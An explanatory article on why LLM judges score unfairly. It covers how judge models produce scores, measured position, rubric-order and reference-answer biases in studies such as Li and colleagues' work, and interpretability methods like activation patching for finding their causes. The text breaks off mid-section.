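# Why language models score unfairly: attention, tokenisation and training data as candidate causes

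## How a language model produces a score

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. It writes by picking fragments one after another. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to score or compare texts. Researchers use LLM judges to rank chatbots on open-ended questions that have no answer key, and developers use them to supply the reward signal when training new models. They use these judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and the judges are fairly good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

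A judge model's verdict can also change for bad reasons, such as when somebody swaps the order of two answers, writes the score levels as letters instead of numbers, or adds a note that other reviewers liked the answer. Explaining what in the model or its training causes these shifts requires some knowledge of how the model produces a score.

### Two forms of judging

In pointwise scoring the judge gives one answer a score on a scale. A minimal prompt looks like this:

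> The question was "Why is the sky blue?" and the answer was "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light." Rate the answer's accuracy from 1 (wrong) to 5 (fully correct). Reply with one digit. Score:

In pairwise comparison the judge chooses the better of two answers that stand together in the prompt:

> The question was "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A is "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light." Answer B is "The sky reflects the colour of the sea." Which answer is more accurate? Reply with A or B. Verdict:

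Prompts used in practice contain more than this. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) adapts a template for its experiments that contains a task description, the question and answer under evaluation, a rubric (the written description of what each score means) and, optionally, a reference answer with its own score. The template also requires written feedback before the score. Scoring scales vary widely. The sample pointwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 10, and the one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses 0 to 100. Judges can also rank a whole list of answers at once, a less common form that *JudgeStealer* (2026) includes alongside the other two.

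In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues noted that it may miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores probably vary more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. According to the literature review in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of LLM judges marking mathematics, pairwise comparison is central to collecting preference data, while rubric-based grading and educational feedback need pointwise scores.

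Pairwise and pointwise prompts can introduce bias in different ways. A pairwise prompt presents the answers in an arbitrary order and with arbitrary labels. A pointwise prompt has only one answer, but it still lists the rubric levels in some order and gives the scores names.

### From prompt to probabilities

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers. Before a transformer processes a prompt, a separate program called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model then looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token.

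From there on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds something to it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that researchers often use as a judge, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Within a layer the additions come from two sorts of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position's vector on its own. If h is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, then

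h′ = h + (output of the attention heads)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

An attention head computes a query from the current position's vector, and a key and a value from the vector at every position it can reach. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's residual stream. When the model processes "Score:" at the end of the pointwise prompt, one head might draw mostly on the tokens of the answer and another on the description of the scale.

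The causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In the pairwise prompt above, the model therefore computes the vectors for answer A without access to answer B, while the vectors for answer B can include information from answer A. The last position, where the model produces its verdict, can attend to both answers, but this difference in how their vectors were computed remains.

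Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Before a head compares a query with a key, the model rotates each of them by angles that grow with its position in the prompt. The comparison then depends on the difference between the angles, which reflects how far apart the tokens are. Swapping two answers therefore changes the distances from their tokens to the final position, even though the wording of each answer stays the same.

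After the last layer the model uses only the vector at the final position to predict what comes next. It compares this vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and each comparison yields a number, the token's logit. The softmax function, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains in detail, turns logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Raising T flattens the distribution, and lowering it sharpens the distribution.

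A judge gives its score as a score token, such as "4". If u₃ and u₄ are the stored vectors of "3" and "4", and h is the model's final vector after normalisation, then z₃ − z₄ = (u₃ − u₄) · h. Anything that changes h along the direction u₃ − u₄ therefore changes how likely a 3 is relative to a 4, even if it is unrelated to the quality of the answer.

### Reading a score off the probabilities

Suppose that the scores 1 to 5 have probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. If the judge outputs the likeliest token, which is greedy decoding, it gives a 4. That is the stated score. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each score token:

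1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.63

If other tokens take up some of the probability, one first rescales the five values so that they sum to one. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed this weighting in *G-EVAL* for grading summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominates a judge's scores, and that whole-number scores produce many ties. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so they estimated them from 20 sampled outputs per prompt.

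The expected score seems to carry information that the stated score lacks. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judges on pairs of answers with known human preferences. Averaging over the distribution beat taking the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explain much of the gap. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave both answers the same stated score in 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. The expected score was still about 70% accurate on those pairs. An irrelevant influence can likewise change the distribution without changing the stated score.

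Reading the distribution takes some care, and the clean five-way example hides several difficulties:

- The score token may not come first. In one ChatGPT output that *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces, the likeliest opening token was "Score", at about 77%, and the digit arrived only as the fourth token. At the opening position "3" had a probability below 0.1%.
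- A score may take more than one token. With GPT-4o as judge, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses an expected score over the numbers 0 to 100, which requires every number to be a single token. A check in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) showed that this fails for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its first token is a single digit, so the method would turn an 85 into an 8.
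- The distribution may have almost no spread. The judge in *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) put nearly 100% on one label, and recovering the rest took a temperature of 10.

When the prompt asks for an explanation before the score, the model generates the explanation token by token, and the score token then depends on that text as well as on the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that this narrows the distribution of scores. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores on one benchmark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. A bias could enter through an early word of the explanation, and the probabilities at the score token would then indicate high confidence but not where the bias came from.

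### When a shift in the score counts as bias

Scoring bias is a systematic change in a judge's verdict caused by something that should not affect it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, state this as a failure of invariance. Let x be a prompt that contains an answer, s(x) the score, and T a change that leaves the answer's factual content and logic as they were (this T has nothing to do with temperature). An unbiased judge satisfies

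E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E stands for the average. For pairwise comparison the matching condition is that a given answer should win with the same probability whether it stands first or second. A judge that breaks this condition has position bias.

Averaging over many prompts can hide changes in individual scores. If renaming the score labels raises half of the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, the mean doesn't change. Li and colleagues instead compare scores answer by answer. Their flip rate is the share of answers whose score changes when the prompt changes, and their mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change. Neither measure shows whether scores rose or fell, so they also report how often the judge gives each score.

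Swapping two answers or reversing the order of the rubric levels clearly leaves quality unchanged, but this is harder to establish for other choices of T. Xu and colleagues also tested changes in length and tone, which required a language model to rewrite the answer, and confirmed with a human evaluation that the rewrites kept the same rated quality. Adding a reference answer with a score is a less clear case. It gives the judge information about what that score means, so some change in the judge's scores may be reasonable.

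Random variation differs from bias because it averages out over enough runs. If the judge samples its score from the distribution above instead of taking the most likely token, two runs on the same prompt will agree only about 32% of the time (the sum of the five squared probabilities). Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes sampling from the comparison. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) kept it at 1 and measured both effects by repeating a sample of identical pairwise prompts three times and, separately, swapping the answers across the whole benchmark. GPT-4o's repeated verdicts agreed almost perfectly, with a stability of 1.00 after rounding, but it chose the same answer after a swap only 76% of the time, a gap too large for noise to explain.

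Inaccuracy is different from bias. A judge that gives every answer one point too many is inaccurate, but it passes the invariance test. If a judge lowers a score by a point when the labels change from numbers to letters, it is biased, even if the lower score happens to be closer to what a human would give. Li and colleagues therefore separate their stability measures, which compare a judge's scores with its own earlier scores, from their accuracy measures, which correlate its scores with reference scores from humans or a stronger model. Correlation can't detect a constant error, because adding one point to every score leaves it unchanged.

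### What a small push does

If an irrelevant feature of the prompt adds 0.5 to the logit of "3" and leaves the other logits unchanged, the odds of "3" against every other token are multiplied by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. With the same five probabilities as before, the 0.30 for "3" becomes 0.495, the five values sum to 1.195, and dividing each by that sum gives the new distribution.

| | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | Stated score | Expected score |
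|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.63 |
| After | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.414 | 0.377 | 0.126 | 3 | 3.53 |

The stated score falls by a whole point, while the expected score falls by only a tenth. A small internal shift can change a verdict if the verdict was already close. Here, the stated score changes once the push exceeds ln(0.45 / 0.30), about 0.41. A push of 0.4 would have left the stated score at 4 and still lowered the expected score to about 3.55. If the judge had instead put 98% on "4" and 1% on "3", the push would have needed to exceed ln(98), about 4.6, to change the stated score.

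A count of flipped verdicts therefore depends on both the strength of the push and the number of cases that lay near a boundary. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that verdicts more often stay the same when the two answers are swapped if the answers differ more in quality. An experimenter who alters one attention head and checks only the stated score may miss a real effect, or may mistake a slight effect for a large one because it happened to move the score across a boundary.

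### Where a cause could lie

The candidate causes fall into three groups. The first is attention and position. The causal mask, RoPE and particular attention heads may give text more influence in some positions than in others. The second is tokens. A model may have a token prior, which is a preference for a label or number independent of the content being judged. Zheng and colleagues found such a bias in Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, which favoured the name "Assistant A" itself. The way a tokeniser splits numbers may also matter. The third is training data, which includes the web text used in pretraining and the human preferences and sample judgments that developers use later. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or the transformer's left-to-right design, but they left the question to future work.

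These explanations apply at different levels. Training sets the model's weights, the weights determine what the attention heads and MLPs do with a given prompt, and the model receives the prompt and gives its verdict as tokens. Suppose the better answer came first in most of the comparisons a judge saw during training. The judge might then have learned attention heads that favour the first answer, which would raise the logit for "A". Explanations of that bias in terms of data, attention and tokens could all be true at once.

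## Which scoring biases have been measured

An explanation of scoring bias has to fit the measurements of how often scores change, in which direction, and in which judges. The broadest set of measurements for pointwise scoring comes from Li and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, who released their study in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They changed the judge's prompt and kept the answer the same. Other researchers have measured score shifts caused by cues inside the prompt, such as an author's prestige or a claimed consensus among reviewers.

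### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

The five judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 (an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, and Mistral-Small-24B. They scored answers from four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Material | Answers | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen Bench | 695 tasks, each with its own criteria | 2,780 | Yes |
| FLASK | 200 prompts, 12 rubrics | 2,001 | Yes |
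| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn chat prompts | 320 | No |
| Vicuna Bench | 80 single-turn chat prompts | 320 | No |

For the two benchmarks without human scores, the team used scores from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, as the standard.

The baseline prompt listed the rubric from 1 up to 5, named the scores with ordinary digits and contained no reference answer. Li and colleagues then made one kind of change at a time:

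- They listed the rubric from 5 down to 1, or in random order.
- They replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals.
- They added a reference answer marked with a score from 1 to 5.

None of these changes altered what the digits mean, as reversing the scale so that 1 is best would do.

The flip rate is the share of scores that changed. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change over all answers, including those whose score stayed the same. Dividing the mean absolute deviation by the flip rate gives the average size of the change among only the scores that changed.

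On BiGGen Bench, listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores, 28.6% of Qwen3-32B's and 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's. The mean absolute deviation for Qwen3-8B was 0.53, so the scores that changed moved by about 1.15 points on average. At least 85% of those changes must therefore have been a single point, as one would expect if the rubric's order influences the judge only slightly.

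Li and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable judges are more stable. The best evidence for this is the comparison between the two Qwen3 models, since they come from the same family. The other judges differ in developer and training as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Changing the rubric order or the score labels had little effect on the overall distribution of scores, except for Qwen3-8B. Almost a quarter of GPT-4o's scores changed when the rubric was in descending order, but it still gave each score about as often as before. The increases and decreases must therefore have roughly cancelled out, so a descending rubric does not simply push GPT-4o towards higher scores. The judges also favoured certain scores under the original prompt. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, and Mistral-Small gave more 4s than human graders did.

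Reference answers had a larger effect. On BiGGen Bench, adding a reference answer marked 5 changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores, nearly twice as many as reversing the rubric. When the reference was marked 1 to 4, judges tended to give scores closer to that mark, most clearly DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models.

It's hard to tell how much of this comes from the number attached to the reference. The baseline prompt had no reference, so adding one marked 5 also gives the judge an example of a good answer. BiGGen Bench and FLASK supply only references worth a 5, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write the lower-scoring ones. One model wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of a score, such as 2, and the other checked the fit. They repeated this until the answer matched. A reference marked 2 was therefore also a worse answer than one marked 5, and either the text or the number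 could have lowered the scores. Separating the two effects would require testing the same text with different marks.

### Repeat runs as a baseline

A changed score is evidence of bias only if the score would have stayed the same under an unchanged prompt. An experimenter can estimate random variation by running the same prompt twice and computing the flip rate between the two runs. A change to the prompt has to produce more flips than this baseline to indicate bias.

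The baseline can be high. At temperature 1, the judge in the earlier five-score example would disagree with itself in 68% of repeat runs, more than any of the flip rates above. The temperature of 0 that Li and colleagues used should remove most of this variation, but perhaps not all. Providers of hosted models process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. These judges write feedback before the score, so one different word early on could change the score.

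To study this kind of variation, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. Yagubyan also reports a "flip rate", but defines it as the share of trials that disagree with the majority verdict on that pair. This rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1, and fell to 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0.

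These figures need converting before they can be compared with Li and colleagues' flip rates. If a fraction f of trials fall outside the majority, two runs disagree with a probability of at most 2f. At temperature 0, two runs would therefore disagree on at most about 6% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 16% for GPT-4.1-mini. These limits may still overstate the random variation, because Yagubyan describes randomising the order of the two answers between trials, which could have caused some of the flips.

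Li and colleagues ran the scoring for their reference standard three times and took the majority vote, but they report no repeat runs for their five judges. Their flip rates therefore include an unknown amount of random variation. This variation seems unlikely to explain a flip rate of 46.2% at temperature 0, and it can't explain why scores moved towards the reference's mark, since it wouldn't favour that direction. Smaller gaps, such as the one between GPT-4o's 23.6% and Qwen3-32B's 28.6%, are less certain.

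### Changes that raise agreement with humans

A shift in the score shows that two prompts disagree, but it doesn't show which of them gave the better score. For that, Li and colleagues used Spearman's correlation with human scores, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the answers identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. These are their results on BiGGen Bench for two of the judges:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
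|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.567 | 0.509 |
| Rubric from 5 down to 1 | 0.584 | 0.522 |
| Rubric in random order | 0.595 | 0.483 |
| Letter grades | 0.563 | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 0.575 | 0.481 |

The descending rubric changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores and slightly raised the model's agreement with humans. On other benchmarks it lowered agreement. The model's correlation with human scores fell from 0.504 to 0.489 on FLASK, and its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores fell from 0.664 to 0.550 on Vicuna Bench. Roman numeral labels raised GPT-4o's agreement in most comparisons but usually lowered that of DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models.

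The shifts can still be harmful, but these results mean we cannot assume that the usual layout, with digits running from 1 to 5, is the unbiased one. A cause that acts through position may distort the baseline scores as much as the changed ones.

The reference marked 5 changed more of GPT-4o's scores than the other prompt changes did, but across judges it also gave some of the best agreement with humans on both BiGGen Bench and FLASK. Much of that 45.5% may therefore be correction, with the judge using relevant information from the reference. An explanation of reference effects has to account for both this benefit and the pull towards lower marks.

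### Which rubric positions attract a score

A flip rate also can't show why the judge's score changed. When the rubric runs from 5 down to 1, the description of a 5 comes first. If scores rise, the judge may favour whichever description comes first, or it may interpret the description of a 5 differently when it precedes the others. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Inside the Unfair Judge*, describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of position.

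The test treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question whose options are the score levels. A five-point rubric appears in ten orders, five from rotating the ascending list (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and so on) and five from rotating the descending one. Across the ten, every score appears in every position exactly twice. A judge that always gives a certain answer a 4 will therefore pick each position twice, even if it favours 4s. Without position bias, each position should receive 20% of the choices.

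The team ran six open-weight judges at temperature 0 on MT-Bench, Vicuna Bench, HANNA (human-written stories) and SummEval (news summaries). GPT-OSS is OpenAI's open-weight family and Gemma is Google's. The table shows the share of choices that went to the first and last rubric positions on the two datasets with human ratings.

| Judge | SummEval, first | SummEval, last | HANNA, first | HANNA, last |
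|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 29.3% |

Under the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B favours the first position, while Gemma-3-27B favours the last. Model size does not predict the strength of the bias. The larger GPT-OSS model is almost neutral, but the larger Gemma model is the most biased of the six models.

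To estimate how strong the preference is, Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the judges' choices. The appeal of score k in position p for item i is

u = γ(i, k) + β(k) + α(p)

where γ is how well the score suits the item, β is the judge's general liking for that score, and α is the pull of the position. The standard deviation of α across positions, averaged over the datasets, ranged from 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. Since α acts on the log-odds, an advantage of 0.72 roughly doubles the odds of a choice. The team estimated these numbers from the scores the judges gave, so they describe the size of the push but not where in the model it arises.

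In this study, the team ran the ordinary 1-to-5 order ten times as well as running ten different orders. Averaging over the ten different orders improved the correlation with human ratings. Averaging over the ten repeats gave only 8% of that improvement, while averaging over three different orders gave 70%. Random variation between runs therefore accounts for little of the effect. The improvement was clearest for judges with a strong position preference, and it was statistically detectable in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

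Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt:

- Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the average position effect at 99% of its original strength.
- Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list raised it to 121%.
- Asking for a step-by-step check lowered it to 92%.
- Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, lowered it to 66%.

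Changing the temperature made almost no difference to the bias. The bias also appeared with two, three and nine rubric levels, and in Gemma-3-27B it was about twice as strong with nine levels as with five. An explanation therefore can't depend on the list format or on sampling. It should also explain why reference points help when a direct instruction doesn't. Perhaps position affects a judge's scores more when the meaning of the levels is unclear, but the experiment did not test that.

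The order of the rubric can affect which answer wins. On the three datasets with several answers per prompt, the team ranked the answers by their average score over the ten orders, then by their average over ten runs of the fixed order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which has hardly any position preference on average, it differed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from ties, because ten runs of one order at temperature 0 give nearly the same whole number each time, while averaging over different orders can separate two answers that both scored 4 in the fixed order.

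A second effect appeared when the judge scored several criteria in one prompt, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its score in 58 of 60 statistical tests, and in one case the average moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This may have a different cause from rubric-level bias, because the judge writes its scores in the order listed and can draw on earlier scores when it reaches later criteria.

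### Which of two answers wins

In pairwise comparison, a single order can't separate the quality of an answer from the effect of its position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why with a simple model. Let θ be the judge's preference for answer A on its merits and β its preference for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

2θ + 2β when A comes first

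2θ − 2β when B comes first

An experimenter who tests only the first order learns θ + β and can't tell a better answer from a better position. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 4β, so swapping the order reveals the position preference.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to pairs of news summaries from SummEval. Three judges compared each pair in both orders at temperature 0 and answered A, B or C, with C for a tie. The table shows the number of pairs for which the verdict depended on the order.

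| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Other patterns | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |

The study's SummEval set has 1,000 pairs. If the counts cover all of them, the order of the summaries affected about nine in ten of Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdicts. For two equally good summaries, the estimates of β imply odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the second for GPT-4o-mini and about 110 to 1 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Those odds are rough, because the same method gave an estimate of 1.40 for an artificial judge with a true β of 2.0.

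A repeat run is less important here because the flips mostly went in one direction. If random variation had caused them, GPT-4o-mini should have chosen the first position both times about as often as the second, but the split was 27 to 273. However, the experiment can't distinguish a preference for second place from a preference for the letter B, because the prompt always calls the first summary "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B".

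Yagubyan reports a bias in the opposite direction for GPT-4o-mini. "A" won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 questions (72%), and a split at least that uneven would occur about 2.4% of the time if the judge had no preference. GPT-4.1-mini chose "A" on 17 of 29, which is compatible with chance. Yagubyan interprets the GPT-4o-mini result as a preference for the answer shown first.

Whether the study supports that depends on what "A" means, which the paper defines inconsistently. According to the methods section, the order was random in each trial, and in the results "A" means the first answer shown. But according to the limitations section, Response A came from GPT-4o-mini and Response B from GPT-4o. If the letters identify which model wrote each answer, random ordering would largely cancel any position effect, and the 72% would show that GPT-4o-mini prefers its own answers. If Response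 A also always came first, the effects of position and authorship can't be separated.

The results for individual questions make it hard to believe the remaining possibility, that "A" means the answer shown first in a random order. On 11 questions GPT-4o-mini gave the same letter in all 50 trials, "A" on ten questions and "B" on one. If the order was random, the judge must have ignored the answers' content on those questions, always choosing whichever answer came first on ten of them and whichever came second on the other. A stable preference for one of the answers is a much simpler explanation. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result, and does not report verdicts separately for each order. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini favours the second answer is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it favours the first.

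If one model's preference really did switch between first and second place, neither the causal mask nor the weights alone could explain the direction, because both are the same for every prompt, assuming the provider had not updated the model between studies. The direction would have to depend on something that varies between prompts, such as the length of the texts, the task or the wording of the instructions, and a good explanation would predict when it reverses.

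The rubric experiment by Xu and colleagues provides better evidence of such a reversal, although the reversal is small. On SummEval, Gemma-3-12B chose the last rubric position 24.3% of the time and the first 21.6%. On Vicuna Bench, it chose the last 19.0% of the time and the first 23.1%. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so a tendency to choose particular scores can't explain this. The datasets differ in their tasks, and the Vicuna Bench prompts also include a reference answer, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the reversal.

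All of these experiments changed the prompt and recorded the verdict, without altering the judge's internal activations or training. Li and colleagues write that the underlying causes of scoring bias "remain to be validated", and suggest looking for them by analysing training data and observing how information flows through the model.

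## What would show that something inside the model causes a bias

To show that part of a judge causes a bias, researchers have to change that part and measure what happens to the verdict. Observing how information flows through the judge, as Li and colleagues suggest, isn't enough. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, and one of its attention heads puts most of its weight on the first answer. The head may produce the preference, but it may also have no effect on the verdict, or reflect a preference that earlier layers have already formed.

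A mechanistic explanation of a scoring bias should specify which components or representations are involved, what they compute, and what will happen if they are changed. A hypothetical explanation is that head 7 in layer 14 copies information from the first answer to the final position, where it raises the logit of that answer's label. If this is right, altering head 7's output will weaken the preference for the first answer, and the judge will still be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

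### Four claims about one head

Different experiments support different claims about head 7:

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Record the head's activity under both orders | The activity differs between the orders |
| Sufficiency | Copy the head's output from one order into a run with the other | The verdict moves towards that of the first run |
| Necessity | Remove the head's output, or replace it with its output from the other order | The position preference shrinks |
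| Normal pathway | Change only what the head passes to one later component | The preference shrinks about as much as when the whole head changes |

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) requires a circuit to be both necessary, meaning that removing it destroys performance on the task, and sufficient, meaning that removing everything else leaves performance intact. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, because transformers often contain backups. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in which some heads stayed mostly inactive until researchers removed the heads that normally did the job. If head 7 has a backup, removing it may leave the bias intact even though head 7 normally causes it.

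*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two more standards. A circuit should be consistent, meaning most of its components recur across examples, and specific, meaning it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

Evidence that a component causes a bias should show that its effect is specific to that bias. The late components that write the score token affect every verdict, fair or unfair, so changing them will change biased verdicts too. To show that head 7 carries the position preference in particular, an experimenter would also test it on pairs where the order stays fixed and the quality changes, and should find a much smaller effect there.

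It is hard to show that a circuit is both specific to its task and consistent across examples. Li and Subramani traced circuits for six tasks in five models. When they treated whole heads and MLPs as the units, one tracing method found circuits that were almost entirely unspecific. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific but hardly consistent. In the median case, neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only 3.9% of an example's circuit.

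### Methods that only observe

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives to each earlier position. It can show whether head 7 attends more to the first answer than to the second, but not whether that difference affects the score, because the value vector at a heavily weighted position may be short or point in a direction that later layers don't use. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) lists reliance on attention patterns as a weakness of tracing circuits by hand, for the same reason.

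A linear probe is a simple regression or classifier trained to predict some property from an activation vector, such as whether an answer came first. A successful probe shows that the vector contains this information, but not that the verdict depends on it, since a language model needs information about word order for many purposes besides judging. Probes can also overfit. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), a probe trained on 200 examples, with vectors of about 4,000 numbers, sometimes matched human labels less well than a readout that had never used those labels.

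The logit lens converts the residual stream after an earlier layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. For a pointwise judge, this gives a distribution over the scores at every layer, which *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) uses to find the depth at which a rating forms. Running the logit lens on the same rubric in two orders could show whether the scores differ from layer 10 onwards or only from layer 25. If they don't differ in early layers, that is only weak evidence that the order has had no effect there, since the model may represent the score in directions that don't match its output tokens.

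### Activation patching

In activation patching, the experimenter runs a "clean" prompt and stores its activations, runs a "corrupt" prompt, and then runs the corrupt prompt again with one activation replaced by the stored clean one. The names "clean" and "corrupt" don't fit order bias very well, since neither order is the correct one.

Answer X is labelled A and answer Y is labelled B in both prompts, but the clean prompt shows X first and the corrupt prompt shows Y first. At the verdict, the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" measures the preference for X in either order. Suppose it is 2.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupt run, so the judge picks whichever answer comes first. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, these values correspond to a preference of 0.25 for X on its merits and 0.75 for the answer shown first.

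The experimenter now runs the corrupt prompt with head 7's clean output at the final position, and the difference rises to 1.4. The usual measure of the effect, which Vasava and Jiang also use for judges, is

effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

which here gives

(1.4 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible. A score of 0.8 means head 7's clean output is nearly sufficient to restore the preference for X, but it doesn't mean head 7 is responsible for 80% of the bias. If an earlier head sends the signal to head 7 and a later MLP passes it on, patching any one of the three could give 0.8, and the three effects would then sum to 2.4.

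Each label needs to move with its answer. In an ordinary swap the letters stay in place, so X is "A" in one prompt and "B" in the other. A late activation that favours the output "A" would then support X in the clean run and Y in the patched run, and the formula would give a misleading result.

The experimenter can also patch in the other direction, putting head 7's corrupt output into the clean run. Suppose the difference then falls only from 2.0 to 1.8. That is 0.2 out of a gap of 3.0, or about 7%, so the clean verdict depends little on head 7's normal output, perhaps because other heads carry the same information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls patching clean output into the corrupt run denoising and associates it with sufficiency. It calls the reverse noising and associates it with necessity. For order bias, where the choice of "clean" is arbitrary,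 it makes sense to run both and repeat them with the roles of the two orders swapped.

### Approximations and single paths

Patching every connection one at a time takes too long in a large model. Feldhus and colleagues counted about 1.46 million candidate connections for a single judging task in Gemma-3-12B. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead:

effect ≈ (other activation − current activation) · (gradient of the output measure)

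The gradient is how quickly the output measure changes as the activation changes. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate all the effects. Edge attribution patching applies this estimate to the connections between components, called edges, and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

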